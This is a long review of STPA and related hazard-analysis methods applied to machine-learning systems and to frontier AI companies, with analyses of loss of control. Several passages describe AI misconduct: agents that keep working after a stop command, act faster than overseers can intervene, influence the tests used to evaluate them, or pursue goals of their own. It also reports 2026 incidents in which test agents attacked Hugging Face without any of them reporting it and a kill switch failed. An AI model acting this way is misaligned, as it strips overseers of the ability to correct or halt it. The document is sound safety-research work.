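| | Model development | 12 | Developers made design decisions without timely advice from clinicians |
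| | Use on the ward | 12 | Frequent false alarms lead doctors to ignore the warnings |
| Insulin dosing, reinforcement learning | Operation of the device | 17 | The glucose monitor takes readings more or less often than expected |
| | Design of the agent | No count given | The training environment leaves out some groups of patients |
| | Patient care | No count given | Caregivers misinterpret the device's alerts |
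| Storyboards, text-to-image model | Data processing | 22 | An overloaded team delivers its filtering requirements too late |
| | Integration into a product | 16 | A team reuses filter settings meant for another purpose |
| | Use by a filmmaker | 9 | The client gives unclear instructions |

The counts do not show which system is more dangerous, because they also depend on how many control actions the analysts examined. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on the storyboard analysis for each boundary, after eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Some of the results were already well known, such as the risk that a model will produce sexual images of people without their consent. The researchers also found that filters based on English words could affect how language changes, a result they believed was new.

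The choice of system boundary strongly affected the results. In the analysis of the insulin device in operation, every unsafe control action involved giving too much or too little insulin, and none related directly to a social or ethical risk. But clinical trials often leave out minority patients and people with several illnesses, so standard doses suit some patients better than others. The analysts found this problem only when they moved the boundary to the design of the agent, where a developer might train it on too narrow a range of patients.

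### Following the guidelines

PHASE's worked example is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. As in the handbook, analysts first identify stakeholders and what they value. PHASE then directs them to three kinds of loss. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones, such as death and damage to property. Performance-related losses include lost time, money or reputation. Sociotechnical losses cover harms such as injustice and loss of privacy or identity. The COMPAS example lists loss of justice, privacy, the judge's credibility and the reputation of Northpointe, the program's maker.

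To find sociotechnical losses, analysts consult regulations and a published classification of algorithmic harms. Its categories include allocative harms, where a system distributes opportunities or penalties unfairly, and quality-of-service harms, where it works worse for some groups. The handbook already lets stakeholders count anything they value as a loss, so this adds guidance without changing the method. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements, similarly treats fairness as something stakeholders can lose. Rismani and colleagues originally wrote that PHASE requires analysts to consider a broad set of sociotechnical harms. In a revision, they accept that it cannot force anyone to be thorough, but argue that an explicit list lets others see what is missing.

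Analysts then choose a boundary and write two to six hazards for it. The COMPAS example has separate boundaries for a judge's use of the program, the preparation of the data and the development of the model. One hazard in data preparation is that the data does not cover specific racial groups.

Some of the other hazards would not pass the handbook's tests. "The judge misuses the system" describes a controller's action rather than a state of the system, and "the developers do not understand how the model makes its predictions" is a possible cause. The guidelines then link the unsafe control action "the judge enters incorrect information" to the hazard of misuse, which nearly repeats it. To illustrate, a hazard such as "the court is relying on a risk score that does not apply to the defendant" would give the analyst more to look for, including cases where the judge does everything correctly.

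PHASE recommends starting the control structure in Step 2 with three or four controllers and controlled processes, and four or five control actions. Step 3 uses the handbook's four types of unsafe control action. PHASE applies them to a program that removes outliers (unusual records) from the training data. The program could remove too many records or too few, run before anyone has dealt with missing values, or keep deleting records for too long. Each could leave the developers with a low-quality dataset.

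In Step 4, analysts write at least two to five loss scenarios for a typical unsafe control action. For example, a judge might enter incorrect information because she doesn't know what data COMPAS needs, and the program returns a score but gives no feedback on the quality of her entries. PHASE ends with this step and mentions safety requirements without giving a procedure for writing them, so a team that wants to change the system still needs the handbook.

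Four people tried an early draft of the PHASE guidelines, and the researchers later taught PHASE to graduate students and at workshops. They used the feedback to make the guidelines clearer, but these trials didn't test whether PHASE helps people find more hazards.

### Is the model a controller?

A model's position in the control structure depends on what people do with its output. Rismani and colleagues drew two versions of the sepsis case. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, they are above the software in the diagram and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to use it, the software is above the doctors and the alarm is a control action.

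Whether analysts model the alarm as a control action or as feedback affects when they examine it and who has to act on the result. If it is a control action, they check in Step 3 whether it could be missing, false or late, and write constraints for the software. If it is feedback, they examine the doctor's decision to order a blood test in Step 3, and consider a missing alarm in Step 4 as one reason the doctor might not order it. Formal policy may not settle which model is right. If doctors can overrule the alarm but must justify each refusal in writing, a tired doctor may treat it as an order, and an analyst could reasonably model it as a control action.

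A model can also be both a controller and a controlled process. In the storyboard case, a product team sets the threshold of a filter, and the filter controls which prompts reach the image generator. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) counts such technical safeguards as controllers, along with human oversight. The insulin agent controls the pump when the device is running, but it is a controlled process while a developer designs its rewards and training environment. If it keeps learning after deployment, it is both at once, and the diagram should show who can stop the learning.

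The insulin diagram also shows the glucose monitor as a controller, although its readings are feedback. The analysts still considered what would happen if the readings were wrong.

### Describing beliefs that nobody can read

PHASE describes the insulin agent in STPA's usual terms, with the agent's map of its environment as the process model and its reward model as the control algorithm. But developers use rewards to shape an agent during training, and an analyst cannot predict from the rewards exactly how the trained agent will behave.

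Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, give the standard formula for what training aims at. A policy, written π, is a rule that turns the state of the environment into an action. Training searches for the policy with the highest value of:

E[Σ γᵗ rₜ | π]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 12 per cent of an immediate one. E is the expected value, or average, when the agent follows π. If developers choose the rewards or the discount badly, the agent may lower blood glucose quickly but harm the patient's long-term health. Rismani and colleagues give this as a loss scenario and attribute it to a badly specified reward function. Because the formula is an average, an agent can also score well overall and still choose dangerous doses in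 situations that were rare in training.

PHASE uses the same four conditions for control that Falzone and Treynor Sloss took from Ashby. For the insulin agent, an analyst can still establish three of them (the intended goal, the available actions and the information the agent receives) without examining the neural network. Suppose the agent receives glucose readings but no information about exercise. If two patients have identical readings and one is about to go running, the agent has no basis for dosing them differently, whatever it has learned. This is missing feedback, as in the road-closure program, and an analyst can find it by checking what information the agent receives.

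The agent's model of how insulin works is harder to write down. Rismani and colleagues point out that developers control a machine learning model's data and architecture but not what it learns, which makes it difficult to draw a useful boundary around the model alone. The analyst can instead write the process model as a guess and then test it. For example, the analyst might write that the agent "doses as if every patient responds to insulin like the patients in training", then run the agent on simulated patients who respond more slowly.

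### Data, training and evaluation

In the sepsis case, the data team and the manager of the hospital's database are controllers, and the dataset is a controlled process. One hazard is that the dataset contains information that exists only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, one variable might record whether a doctor has ordered a blood test. Babies with an order are much more likely to have sepsis, so the model would score well on past records. But on the ward, it would raise its alarm mainly after the doctor had ordered the test, too late to be useful. Every part would be working as specified, and a check of the model's accuracy on those records could miss the problem. Rismani and colleagues trace such mistakes to a data team that did not talk to the right people, such as the hospital's physicians.

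Evaluation gives developers feedback about a model, but that feedback can be misleading, like the sunlit sensor's reading in the thermostat example. Suppose a sepsis model detects 90 per cent of cases in a group that makes up 95 per cent of the sick babies, but only 40 per cent of cases in everyone else. Its overall detection rate is 87.5 per cent. A developer who sees only that figure cannot know that the model misses most cases in the smaller group. The analysts found a similar scenario in which developers tune a model for overall accuracy and it treats some groups of patients unfairly.

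PHASE puts data, development and use in separate diagrams, which keeps each one small. But a flawed dataset is then a hazard in one diagram and only a distant cause of harm in another, so someone has to connect them. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys earlier uses of STPA and proposes a different approach, DeepSTPA, which adds control loops to those in an ordinary STPA. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes DeepSTPA as a way to analyse failures across the life cycle of a machine-learning system. A combined diagram makes it easier to trace harm on the ward back to a decision about data, but it is larger and harder to check.

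Even in a diagram of the finished product, a box labelled "model" may leave out the software that turns incoming data into the model's inputs. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) defines the component as the trained model together with that software. For the insulin device, this would include whatever processes the glucose readings. If the monitor starts sending readings every ten minutes instead of every five, an unchanged agent may misjudge how fast glucose is rising.

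### What counts as wrong?

The right command for the road-closure program was clear, because the supplier's file either listed a closure or did not. A filmmaker who types a scene description into an image generator could accept thousands of images, and nobody can list them in advance. Rismani and colleagues therefore defined hazards by how the image relates to what people need. The hazards are that the image does not match the prompt, that the system cannot produce an image, and that the image is unsafe.

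Reducing one of these hazards can increase another. A stricter filter blocks more unsafe images but also blocks more legitimate prompts, and the analysts were concerned that it might exclude language common in marginalised communities. The entry "The team sets the filter threshold too high" isn't useful until the team defines "too high". To do that, it would have to collect prompts from different groups of users, have people judge the results and decide how many mistakes of each kind to accept.

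The sepsis model has a different problem. It is easy to tell afterwards whether an alarm was right, but any statistical model will miss some cases. An analyst might write that the software "does not provide an alarm when the baby is developing sepsis", which is a valid unsafe control action. Inverting it, as the handbook recommends, gives the constraint that the software must always provide an alarm in these cases, which no statistical model can satisfy.

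The constraint is still useful because it shows that the rest of the system has to cope with missed cases. Doctors must keep looking for signs of sepsis when there is no alarm, and the hospital must not cut its checks because it has bought the software. The software needs a requirement it can meet, such as a minimum share of cases detected by a certain time. Such a requirement uses the rates that STPA's developers prefer to avoid, but a statistical component is hard to specify without them. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* recommends that developers use tests of the component to correct unrealistic requirements for the whole system.

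### Systems that change while they run

A model that keeps learning can invalidate an analysis that was correct when the team finished it. PHASE advises analysts to update their work when the system changes. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) gives a more specific procedure for systems in which one part, the managing system, changes how another part does its work. The managing system need not use machine learning.

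The adapted method keeps all four STPA steps and, after Step 2, classifies the changes the system can make. Type 0 changes do not affect safety functions. In Type I, the managing system chooses from options that engineers have already shown to be safe in all conditions. In Type II, the options are safe only in certain conditions, which the system must check before applying one. In Type III, engineers could not establish safety in advance, so the system must assess each option while running.

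An insulin device that switches between dosing programs approved for any patient at any time would be Type I. If a program were approved only for patients without a fever, the change would be Type II, and the analyst would have to ask what happens when the device has an old temperature reading. A device that invents new dosing rules would be Type III. Diemert and Weber then require analysts to consider whether a switch to a safe fallback setting could come too late or not at all. Even for Type 0, they have analysts check whether software that monitors a controller too often could take up processor time the controller needs for critical tasks.

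They also provide a template for the control structure, in which the managing system monitors, analyses, plans and carries out changes using a shared store of knowledge, which they treat as a process model. They applied the method to a water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle, and for the vehicle they identified 45 unsafe control actions and 60 loss scenarios. In one scenario, a sensor slows down, the stored figures relating speed to accuracy are wrong, and the vehicle goes too fast to measure properly.

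The template fits software whose knowledge is stored in parts that engineers can inspect. Analysts cannot divide a neural network into such parts, so the template is more useful for the software that supervises a network than for the network itself. Diemert and Weber acknowledge that they did not compare their version with ordinary STPA and cannot say whether it gives better results.

### Replacing the diagram with tests

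Senczyszyn and colleagues argue that an analyst cannot break a learned policy down into control elements, so they keep Step 1 of STPA but replace the control structure with the stages of a mission. They then run experiments to look for loss scenarios.

Their example is a simulated delivery drone. They trained one agent to do the whole task, then divided the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. To test obstacle avoidance, they placed a tree between the drone and its target and varied the wind. The drone succeeded in every run in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate was 95 per cent at 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. With a cluster of three trees, the success rate was 90 per cent in still air.

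An analyst working only from a diagram could have listed wind as a danger but would not have known where the agent's performance collapses. Based on the results, the researchers proposed an operating limit of 4.5 metres per second and more training in wind. They have not yet published the results of the retraining.

The proposed limit is hard to justify. If the researchers flew 20 runs at each wind speed, as they did for the baseline, a 95 per cent success rate means one failure. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from well under 1 per cent to about 25 per cent. Even in the baseline test, which had no wind, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum. The researchers had defined this as a hazard, yet they concluded that the agent was safe to deploy in similar conditions because it did not crash. STPA is a worst-case method, as they stress,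 so a hazard is unacceptable even when the test ends without a crash.

Because their approach drops the control structure, the analysis also includes no one who decides whether the drone should fly that day or checks the wind forecast. An operating limit protects people only if someone knows the wind speed and has the authority to keep the drone on the ground.

### Does STPA need more than small changes?

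The PHASE cases are good evidence that analysts can usefully apply the four steps to machine learning. In the storyboard case, Rismani and colleagues used the method unaltered to look for social and ethical risks, and found teams that miss each other's deadlines and filters that exclude some users. An audit of the model alone would probably have missed these. But there are only three cases, and the people who carried out the analyses also judged how well the method fitted.

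When the system includes machine learning, STPA is weakest at Step 4, which identifies loss scenarios. One of the seven loss scenarios for the insulin device in operation is "improper design and training of RL algorithm", which covers many possible causes without explaining how a patient gets the wrong dose. The analysis of the agent's design provides more detail, such as unrepresentative training data, but only tests can show whether a particular agent has the problem. So the core method may need few changes, but it must be supplemented with tests. It is probably best to keep the control structure, use its scenarios to choose the tests, and send the results to someone who can retrain or withdraw the agent.

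None of the PHASE cases involves an AI agent that plans and acts across many kinds of task. Such agents complicate Step 3, which starts from a list of control actions. The guidelines warn that generative models can develop new capabilities, which would add control actions missing from the list. A team can at least list the tools and permissions it gives an agent, and withhold the ones it has not analysed. Carlucci and colleagues count PHASE among the first applications of STPA to frontier AI. For frontier AI, the analysis also has to cover the company that grants the agent its permissions.

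## How has STPA been applied to companies that build frontier AI?

Three research papers have applied STPA, or ideas from it, to the companies that build frontier AI or to their systems. The earliest, by Mylius (2025), found technical, human and organisational reasons why a company might lose secret code to its own AI agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) listed general ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues analysed a hypothetical AI company. The papers are not fully independent, because Sean Fillingham co-wrote the last two and both teams thank Mylius for his help.

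Some AI safety researchers use "loss of control" only for cases where nobody controls an AI system any longer and nobody has a clear way to regain control. Carlucci and colleagues define the term more broadly for AI that a company uses internally. By their definition, people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm.

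### An imaginary company and its coding agent

In Carlucci and colleagues' scenario, a company's software engineers use an AI agent to write code. The system boundary is the company. The agent can change the company's shared source code and perhaps also the software that trains and tests new models. The researchers chose this setting because they consider the risk especially acute when an agent has such access.

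Researchers have applied STPA to a model of a frontier AI company, which they based on laws, research and documents published by developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They assumed that the company already limited its AI agent's access, reviewed the agent's code and had a process for dealing with incidents, then looked for what could still go wrong.

The researchers first considered estimating the probability of losing control, as others have done for cyberattacks that use AI. This requires a sequence of steps with a probability for each. Security specialists have catalogued the steps of cyberattacks for years, but nobody has an established list of steps for loss of control, and there has been no catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate. The researchers also rejected fault trees and FMEA because they focus on failed parts, and HAZOP because it assumes each part of the system has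 a clear design intent.

#### Six losses and eight hazards

The six losses are the loss of intellectual property (L-1), integrity in following ethical standards and safety policies (L-2), reputation (L-3), revenue or shareholder value (L-4), legal standing (L-5), and human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase (L-6). The researchers focus on L-1 and L-6.

All six are losses to the company. Carlucci and colleagues treat society as a separate stakeholder at a higher level, with losses of its own. If someone steals a model, for example, the company loses intellectual property, and society may face the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology. They analyzed the two levels separately because they thought a combined analysis would be too diffuse to produce useful requirements. This is a reasonable way to limit the work, but a regulator would probably want to add injury to the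 public to the list of losses before relying on the results.

The hazards are mostly states that could last for months without anyone noticing harm:

| Hazard | State of the system |
|---|---|
| H-1 | The agent has more permissions than its task requires |
| H-2 | The company uses the agent's output without effective independent checks |
| H-3 | Critical feedback reaches people only after automated components have filtered it |
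| H-4 | Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy |
| H-5 | The agent is working on a problem beyond its validated uses |
| H-6 | The agent acts faster than its overseers can detect problems and intervene |
| H-7 | The agent has influenced the tests, tools or data that people use to evaluate it |
| H-8 | Technical dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown |

#### Three tiers of constraint

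The researchers wrote three constraints for each hazard. For H-4, the first requires safeguards to always match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy. The second requires the company to detect when the model has outgrown its safeguards and either strengthen them or restrict what the model can do. The third requires the company, after a loss, to halt the model, audit what it did, repair the harm and keep the model out of use until the company has validated better safeguards.

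The first two tiers match the handbook's two kinds of constraint. The researchers describe the third, which covers recovery, as informal. The third tier is useful here because the first constraint is so hard to verify. A company knows a model's capabilities only through the tests it has run. If those tests miss an ability, the safeguards may look adequate until something goes wrong.

### A stop command that comes too late

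Carlucci and colleagues' control structure has three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the AI agent. The engineer directs the agent, and the agent changes the code. The codebase is the main controlled process, but the engineer and the agent are also controlled processes.

The researchers examined seven control actions and found 22 unsafe control actions. In one of them, the oversight team stops the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. One possible cause is procedural delay, in which the team recognises the danger but the company takes too long to approve the command. Another is delayed feedback, in which evidence of the danger exists but reaches the team late. In both cases, the command is correct and nothing has to break.

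A simple calculation shows how the two delays combine. Let T be the time from the agent's first harmful action until the damage becomes irreversible. The company can prevent irreversible damage only if:

t(feedback) + t(decision) + t(action) < T

Suppose that news of the problem takes 20 minutes to reach the team, approval takes 15 minutes and the command takes one minute to work. The total is 36 minutes, so if T is 30 minutes, the team is too late. The company could bring the total to 26 minutes by cutting either the approval time to five minutes or the feedback time to ten.

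If the company then upgrades the agent to a model that works twice as fast, T falls to 15 minutes. Even with both improvements, the total would be 16 minutes, so the same stop procedure that was adequate for the old model is inadequate for the new one. This is hazard H-4, a mismatch between the safeguards and the model.

The researchers link the late stop command to H-4 but not to H-6, the hazard of an agent that acts faster than people can intervene. H-6 seems the more obvious link, and an engineer looking up the unsafe control actions for H-6 would miss this one. Their first constraint for H-6 also compares a delay with a speed, when the useful comparison is between the delay and the time available. A reviewer can find and correct such mistakes because the researchers published the links and the wording of the constraints.

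A faster command may still not be enough. In another of their scenarios, automated systems pick up the harmful output and pass it on before the command arrives. Stopping the agent does not remove that output from other software, so the company also needs the recovery measures in its third tier of constraints.

The engineer can also stop the agent, which creates an overlap like the ones Leveson warns about. The oversight team might wait because it expects the engineer to act. The researchers used a language model to condense about 250 specific loss scenarios into 35 general types, one of which is this diffusion of responsibility. The shorter list is easier to use, but a company can't tell from "procedural delay" which approval to remove. Someone who knows the company would have to turn it back into a specific scenario.

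### What two other methods added

To find out who would have the authority to stop the agent, an analyst needs to know how the company governs its models. Carlucci and colleagues examined this governance with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Cody Fleming developed in a 2015 MIT thesis. STECA is meant for early in a project, when engineers have only a description of how the system should operate. The analyst checks this description for incomplete control loops, missing responsibilities and poor coordination between controllers.

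AI developers do not publish such a description, so the researchers wrote one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company documents, and legislation. A safety framework is a developer's plan for dealing with severe risks from its models. The researchers identified 15 controllers in this material, compared with three in their STPA, and about 50 points that were incomplete or inconsistent.

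Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model already in use
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The missing authority to pause a model could help explain a late stop command, because the company could lose time deciding who should give the order. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have assigned these duties internally without publishing the details, so the finding doesn't prove that nobody can stop a model, but it is a reason to ask a company who can.

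The researchers also report that the documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. Their own table weakens this claim, because it lists restricting deployment as one of an executive safety officer's decisions. The narrower finding, that the documents name nobody who can pause a model already in use, is better supported.

#### Small changes in ordinary work

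Even a company with clear responsibilities can become less safe over time. Carlucci and colleagues looked for this using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel developed. FRAM describes work as linked activities and examines how ordinary variations in those activities can combine to cause harm. The researchers modelled six activities, including developing software with the agent, adding its changes to the codebase and setting the company's policies.

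They found four patterns, two of which lead to H-4. In the first, the company gradually loosens several safeguards for sensible reasons. For example, it grants an exception to finish urgent work, and leaves its review rules unchanged while the agent produces more and more code. The same pressure for productivity affects all the safeguards, so they may weaken together. In the second, the company replaces the model overnight but keeps safeguards it had adjusted to the previous one, as in the stop command example.

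A third pattern leads to H-7. As the agent writes more of the company's code, tests and documentation, the company increasingly judges new work against the agent's earlier work. If the agent tends to make a particular mistake, the tests may contain it too.

An STPA team could have found these problems by asking how a controller's process model becomes outdated. FRAM probably makes them easier to notice because the analyst starts from normal work rather than from a command that goes wrong. But FRAM is designed for observing what people actually do. The researchers had only documents about what people are supposed to do, so they could not establish whether safeguards were weakening at any company. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not suit an AI that deliberately works against its safeguards.

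Carlucci and colleagues suggest using STECA first, then STPA and then FRAM, although they ran all three in parallel. They did not rank the findings. Google's engineers disagree about whether to use probabilities, but Carlucci's team had no incident histories or operating records to estimate them from, and thought numbers would give a false impression of precision. They leave the ranking to people inside a company, who would have to reduce the long list of candidate findings to something their colleagues could act on.

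### A checklist for losing control

Barrett and colleagues instead wanted to give researchers a common way to describe loss of control, and to help people who run AI systems think of its causes. Their main product is a table of loss scenarios that an analyst can use as prompts in the later steps of STPA, much as a HAZOP team uses guidewords.

The table covers a single control loop, in which a person controls a system that contains AI, and only while the system is in operation. Barrett and colleagues leave out model development, several AI agents working together, and AI that makes or helps make the controller's decisions. They also leave out the managers and regulators above the controller, except where these affect the constraints the controller has to enforce.

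The analysis covers each part of the control loop in turn. The controller may know that a system should be shut down but refuse to do it because the company depends on its revenue. She may relax a rule after a year without accidents, even though the company was only lucky. She may underestimate the AI's capabilities in her process model, which would leave the company with safeguards that are too weak. The AI may also have goals of its own and obey commands only when they do not interfere with those goals.

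Users can read the table in either direction. A safety engineer starts from an effect, such as a shutdown command that does not work, and looks for causes. A policymaker can start from a characteristic of AI, such as its speed, and look for the harm it might cause.

#### Where the choices differ

Barrett and colleagues place the AI inside the controlled process, while Carlucci and colleagues treat their agent as a controller of the codebase. Suppose an agent keeps writing code after an engineer tells it to stop. In Carlucci and colleagues' analysis, this is an unsafe control action by the agent, identified in Step 3, and it leads to a constraint on the agent. An analyst using Barrett and colleagues' table would find it in Step 4, as a correct command that the controlled process does not carry out. This approach may be more likely to make the analyst ask for a way to stop the agent that does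 not depend on its cooperation.

The two teams also use "loss of control" differently. Carlucci and colleagues treat it as a loss, L-6, which the company wants to avoid for its own sake. Barrett and colleagues start from STAMP's much broader idea of control, under which the cold bedroom in the care home also counts as loss of control. This broader idea makes STPA easy to apply to loss of control, but an analyst still has to distinguish a faulty thermostat from an AI that nobody can bring back under control.

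#### Can the method cope with very capable AI?

In arguing for STPA, Barrett and colleagues say that analysts have already used it on organisations where a chief executive controls thousands of people who are collectively more capable than she is. They admit that AI may differ in speed and in the scale on which it could deceive people.

AI agents may also be less likely than employees to report one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, a former OpenAI safety employee writes that none of the 1,200 agents reported the misbehaviour to the company. A chief executive could usually expect at least a few of 1,200 employees to object, so a control structure that works for a company of people may not work for a group of agents.

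Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework would apply to AI far more capable than people. If nobody can control such a system, an analyst cannot draw an effective control structure for it. They say trying could still be valuable, because it might show designers that they should not build the system. This would work only if the analysts asked whether the AI would obey a shutdown command, since drawing an arrow labelled "shut down" does not establish that it would.

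The researchers tested their table on an invented case, in which a national intelligence agency uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found the table straightforward to apply, and many of its rows were relevant. But they had written the table themselves and did not compare it with an ordinary STPA of the same case.

### Connecting STPA to a company's existing safety work

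AI developers already run model evaluations, which test their models for dangerous abilities. Many also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Mylius suggests using STPA alongside both. Evaluation results can inform the process models in an STPA, and an STPA can show which abilities the evaluations need to measure.

In the earlier example, the original stop procedure takes 36 minutes, so it is adequate only if the agent cannot do irreversible damage in that time. To find out, the company would have to measure what the agent can do in 36 minutes with the permissions its engineers actually give it. A general test of programming skill would not be enough. The company could then set the threshold at the point where the agent becomes fast enough to do irreversible damage before the procedure finishes.

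This would address a weakness that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes to thresholds based mainly on capability. Such thresholds often omit the circumstances in which harm would occur, which makes it difficult to justify a particular safeguard. An STPA scenario describes those circumstances.

#### From losses to evidence

Mylius also proposes building safety cases from STPA. He uses a format called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, in which each claim rests on more specific claims and eventually on evidence. The stop command from Carlucci and colleagues' analysis can illustrate one branch:

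1. The agent is safe enough to use inside the company, because the company prevents each unacceptable loss.
2. The company prevents the loss of human control (L-6), because it prevents each hazard that could lead to it.
3. The company prevents a mismatch between safeguards and capabilities (H-4) through certain control actions, including the stop command.
4. The stop command is reliable, because the company has dealt with each way in which it could be unsafe, including being late.
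5. The command will not be late, because the company has dealt with each cause of delay, including slow approval.
6. The evidence is a record of drills in which the team stopped the agent in time.

If an incident shows that the drills were unrealistic, the company can trace the problem upwards to the claims it has to revise. A reviewer can also look for scenarios that have no evidence.

Mylius believes this pattern can build confidence that the safety case has not missed any causes. This is too optimistic, because any gap in the STPA, such as a loss left out in Step 1, will also be in the safety case.

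A long argument can also be weaker than its parts, even when the evidence for each claim is strong. If a case depends on 100 claims, the company is 99 per cent sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. This is not an estimate for any actual case, because real doubts are rarely independent and some safeguards back each other up.

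Mylius cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who doubts that AI companies will produce safety cases that give a high level of assurance. One reason is that it is hard to rule out scheming, in which a model deceives its developers to pursue its own goals. Mylius replies that the scenarios from an STPA would still improve ordinary risk assessments, even if a company deploys a model without such a safety case.

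#### A trial inside a company

Mylius expects objections from developers, who may think STPA is too slow for a competitive industry, too expensive, too subjective, or too unfamiliar to their staff. He answers that a company can begin with one loss and reuse parts of the analysis for other products. He also thinks expert judgement may be the best method available when there is little data and the possible harm is severe.

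Lack of expertise is probably the easiest objection to answer. In 2026, David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, urged AI companies to rely on safety experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Some of those experts would already know STPA.

Mylius proposes a small trial. The company chooses one threat model and assigns one or two people to it. Someone who works in system safety could learn enough about STPA in a few weeks. The analysts then interview the people who know the system, draw the control structure, and write the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. They compare these with the risks the company has already identified. For any new risk, they assess its impact, develop a safeguard and repeat the STPA to see whether the safeguard would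 work. The company tracks the cost throughout to weigh it against the number and severity of the new scenarios.

This is a sensible plan because it uses inside knowledge and limits the expense. The company should write down its existing list of risks before the trial starts, or people may claim they already knew about a finding. It should also count any product delay, which may hurt a company racing its competitors more than the staff time does.

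### What developers and regulators ask for

In 2025, Mylius reviewed the safety frameworks of the main AI developers and found references to workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. He recommended that developers name the method they use so that outsiders can judge their claims about risk.

Some of those frameworks have since changed. Anthropic, for example, issued a new version in February 2026. Carlucci and colleagues used that version and reported no named hazard analysis method in it, but they were looking for governance gaps, not specifically for a method. Ziosi and colleagues wrote that month that many frameworks still focused on what models can do and paid less systematic attention to how companies deploy them.

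The legal requirements that Carlucci and colleagues describe also concern results more than methods. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use internally. They must report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits developers to evaluating and reducing systemic risks, including loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues mention no requirement in either document to use STPA or any other named method. They think neither defines loss of control precisely enough to guide consistent oversight.

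A company could use STPA to help meet these obligations, and the results would give a regulator more to examine than a general statement that experts had discussed the risks. Carlucci and colleagues also want regulators to require companies to regularly report figures on how safeguards perform, such as the time between an alert and an intervention. Because such figures could help an attacker, they suggest publishing summaries and giving the details only to an auditor, in confidence.

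#### Has any developer published its own analysis?

No developer appears to have published an STPA of its frontier models or of the safeguards around them. Google comes closest, since its engineers have published STPA analyses of ordinary software and the company owns Google DeepMind. AI companies may have done analyses that they keep confidential, which outsiders can't learn from or check.

So far, the evidence comes from people who had to guess how the companies work. Carlucci and colleagues found more information in public documents than they had expected, enough to draw a plausible control structure. But they could not confirm that any real company has that structure, measure how long a stop command takes, or find out whether the company's staff had already solved the problem.

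This also means that none of the three papers can show that STPA made an AI company safer. An outside analyst can recommend giving one person clear authority to pause a model, but only the company can check whether someone already has that authority, assign it if not, and test whether the model then stops sooner.

### Agent incidents without a CAST investigation

There does not appear to be a public CAST analysis of any of the 2026 incidents involving AI agents. The attack on Hugging Face would be an obvious candidate. Three staff members from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, investigated it, and OpenAI published their findings. The former employee writing in DT Next gives OpenAI credit for this but complains that the company limited the scope of the investigation. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later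 disclosed further cases and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally.

Carlucci and colleagues draw the system boundary around the developer's organisation, which leaves Hugging Face outside it, and none of their six losses is harm to another company. In their analysis, the attack would count only through its effects on the developer, such as damage to its reputation or legal standing.

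Carnegie Mellon University's presentation *Applications of CAST to Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025) covers work that used CAST on earlier AI incidents. Mylius lists CAST studies of the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. He also points out that a company with an existing STPA could start a CAST investigation quickly because both methods use the same kind of control structure. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still "nascent" in AI safety.

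A CAST investigation could help the current inquiries. According to DT Next, OpenAI failed to respond adequately to three separate warnings about the agents. An investigator would ask whether each warning reached someone with the authority to act, whether that person understood it, and why inaction seemed reasonable at the time. Tom's Hardware also mentions a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. The investigator would ask whether the stop command came too late, never reached the agent, or was received by the agent, which then carried on, because each problem would need a different fix.

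Official investigators may be more likely than researchers to get the answers. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general into the Hugging Face attack. They warn that an investigation centred on "rogue" agents could help OpenAI defend itself, and want investigators to examine the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made.

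*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators obtain activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agents used. For a CAST analysis, they would also need to know who could have stopped the test, what those people knew, and why they let it continue.

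## How good is the evidence that STPA works?

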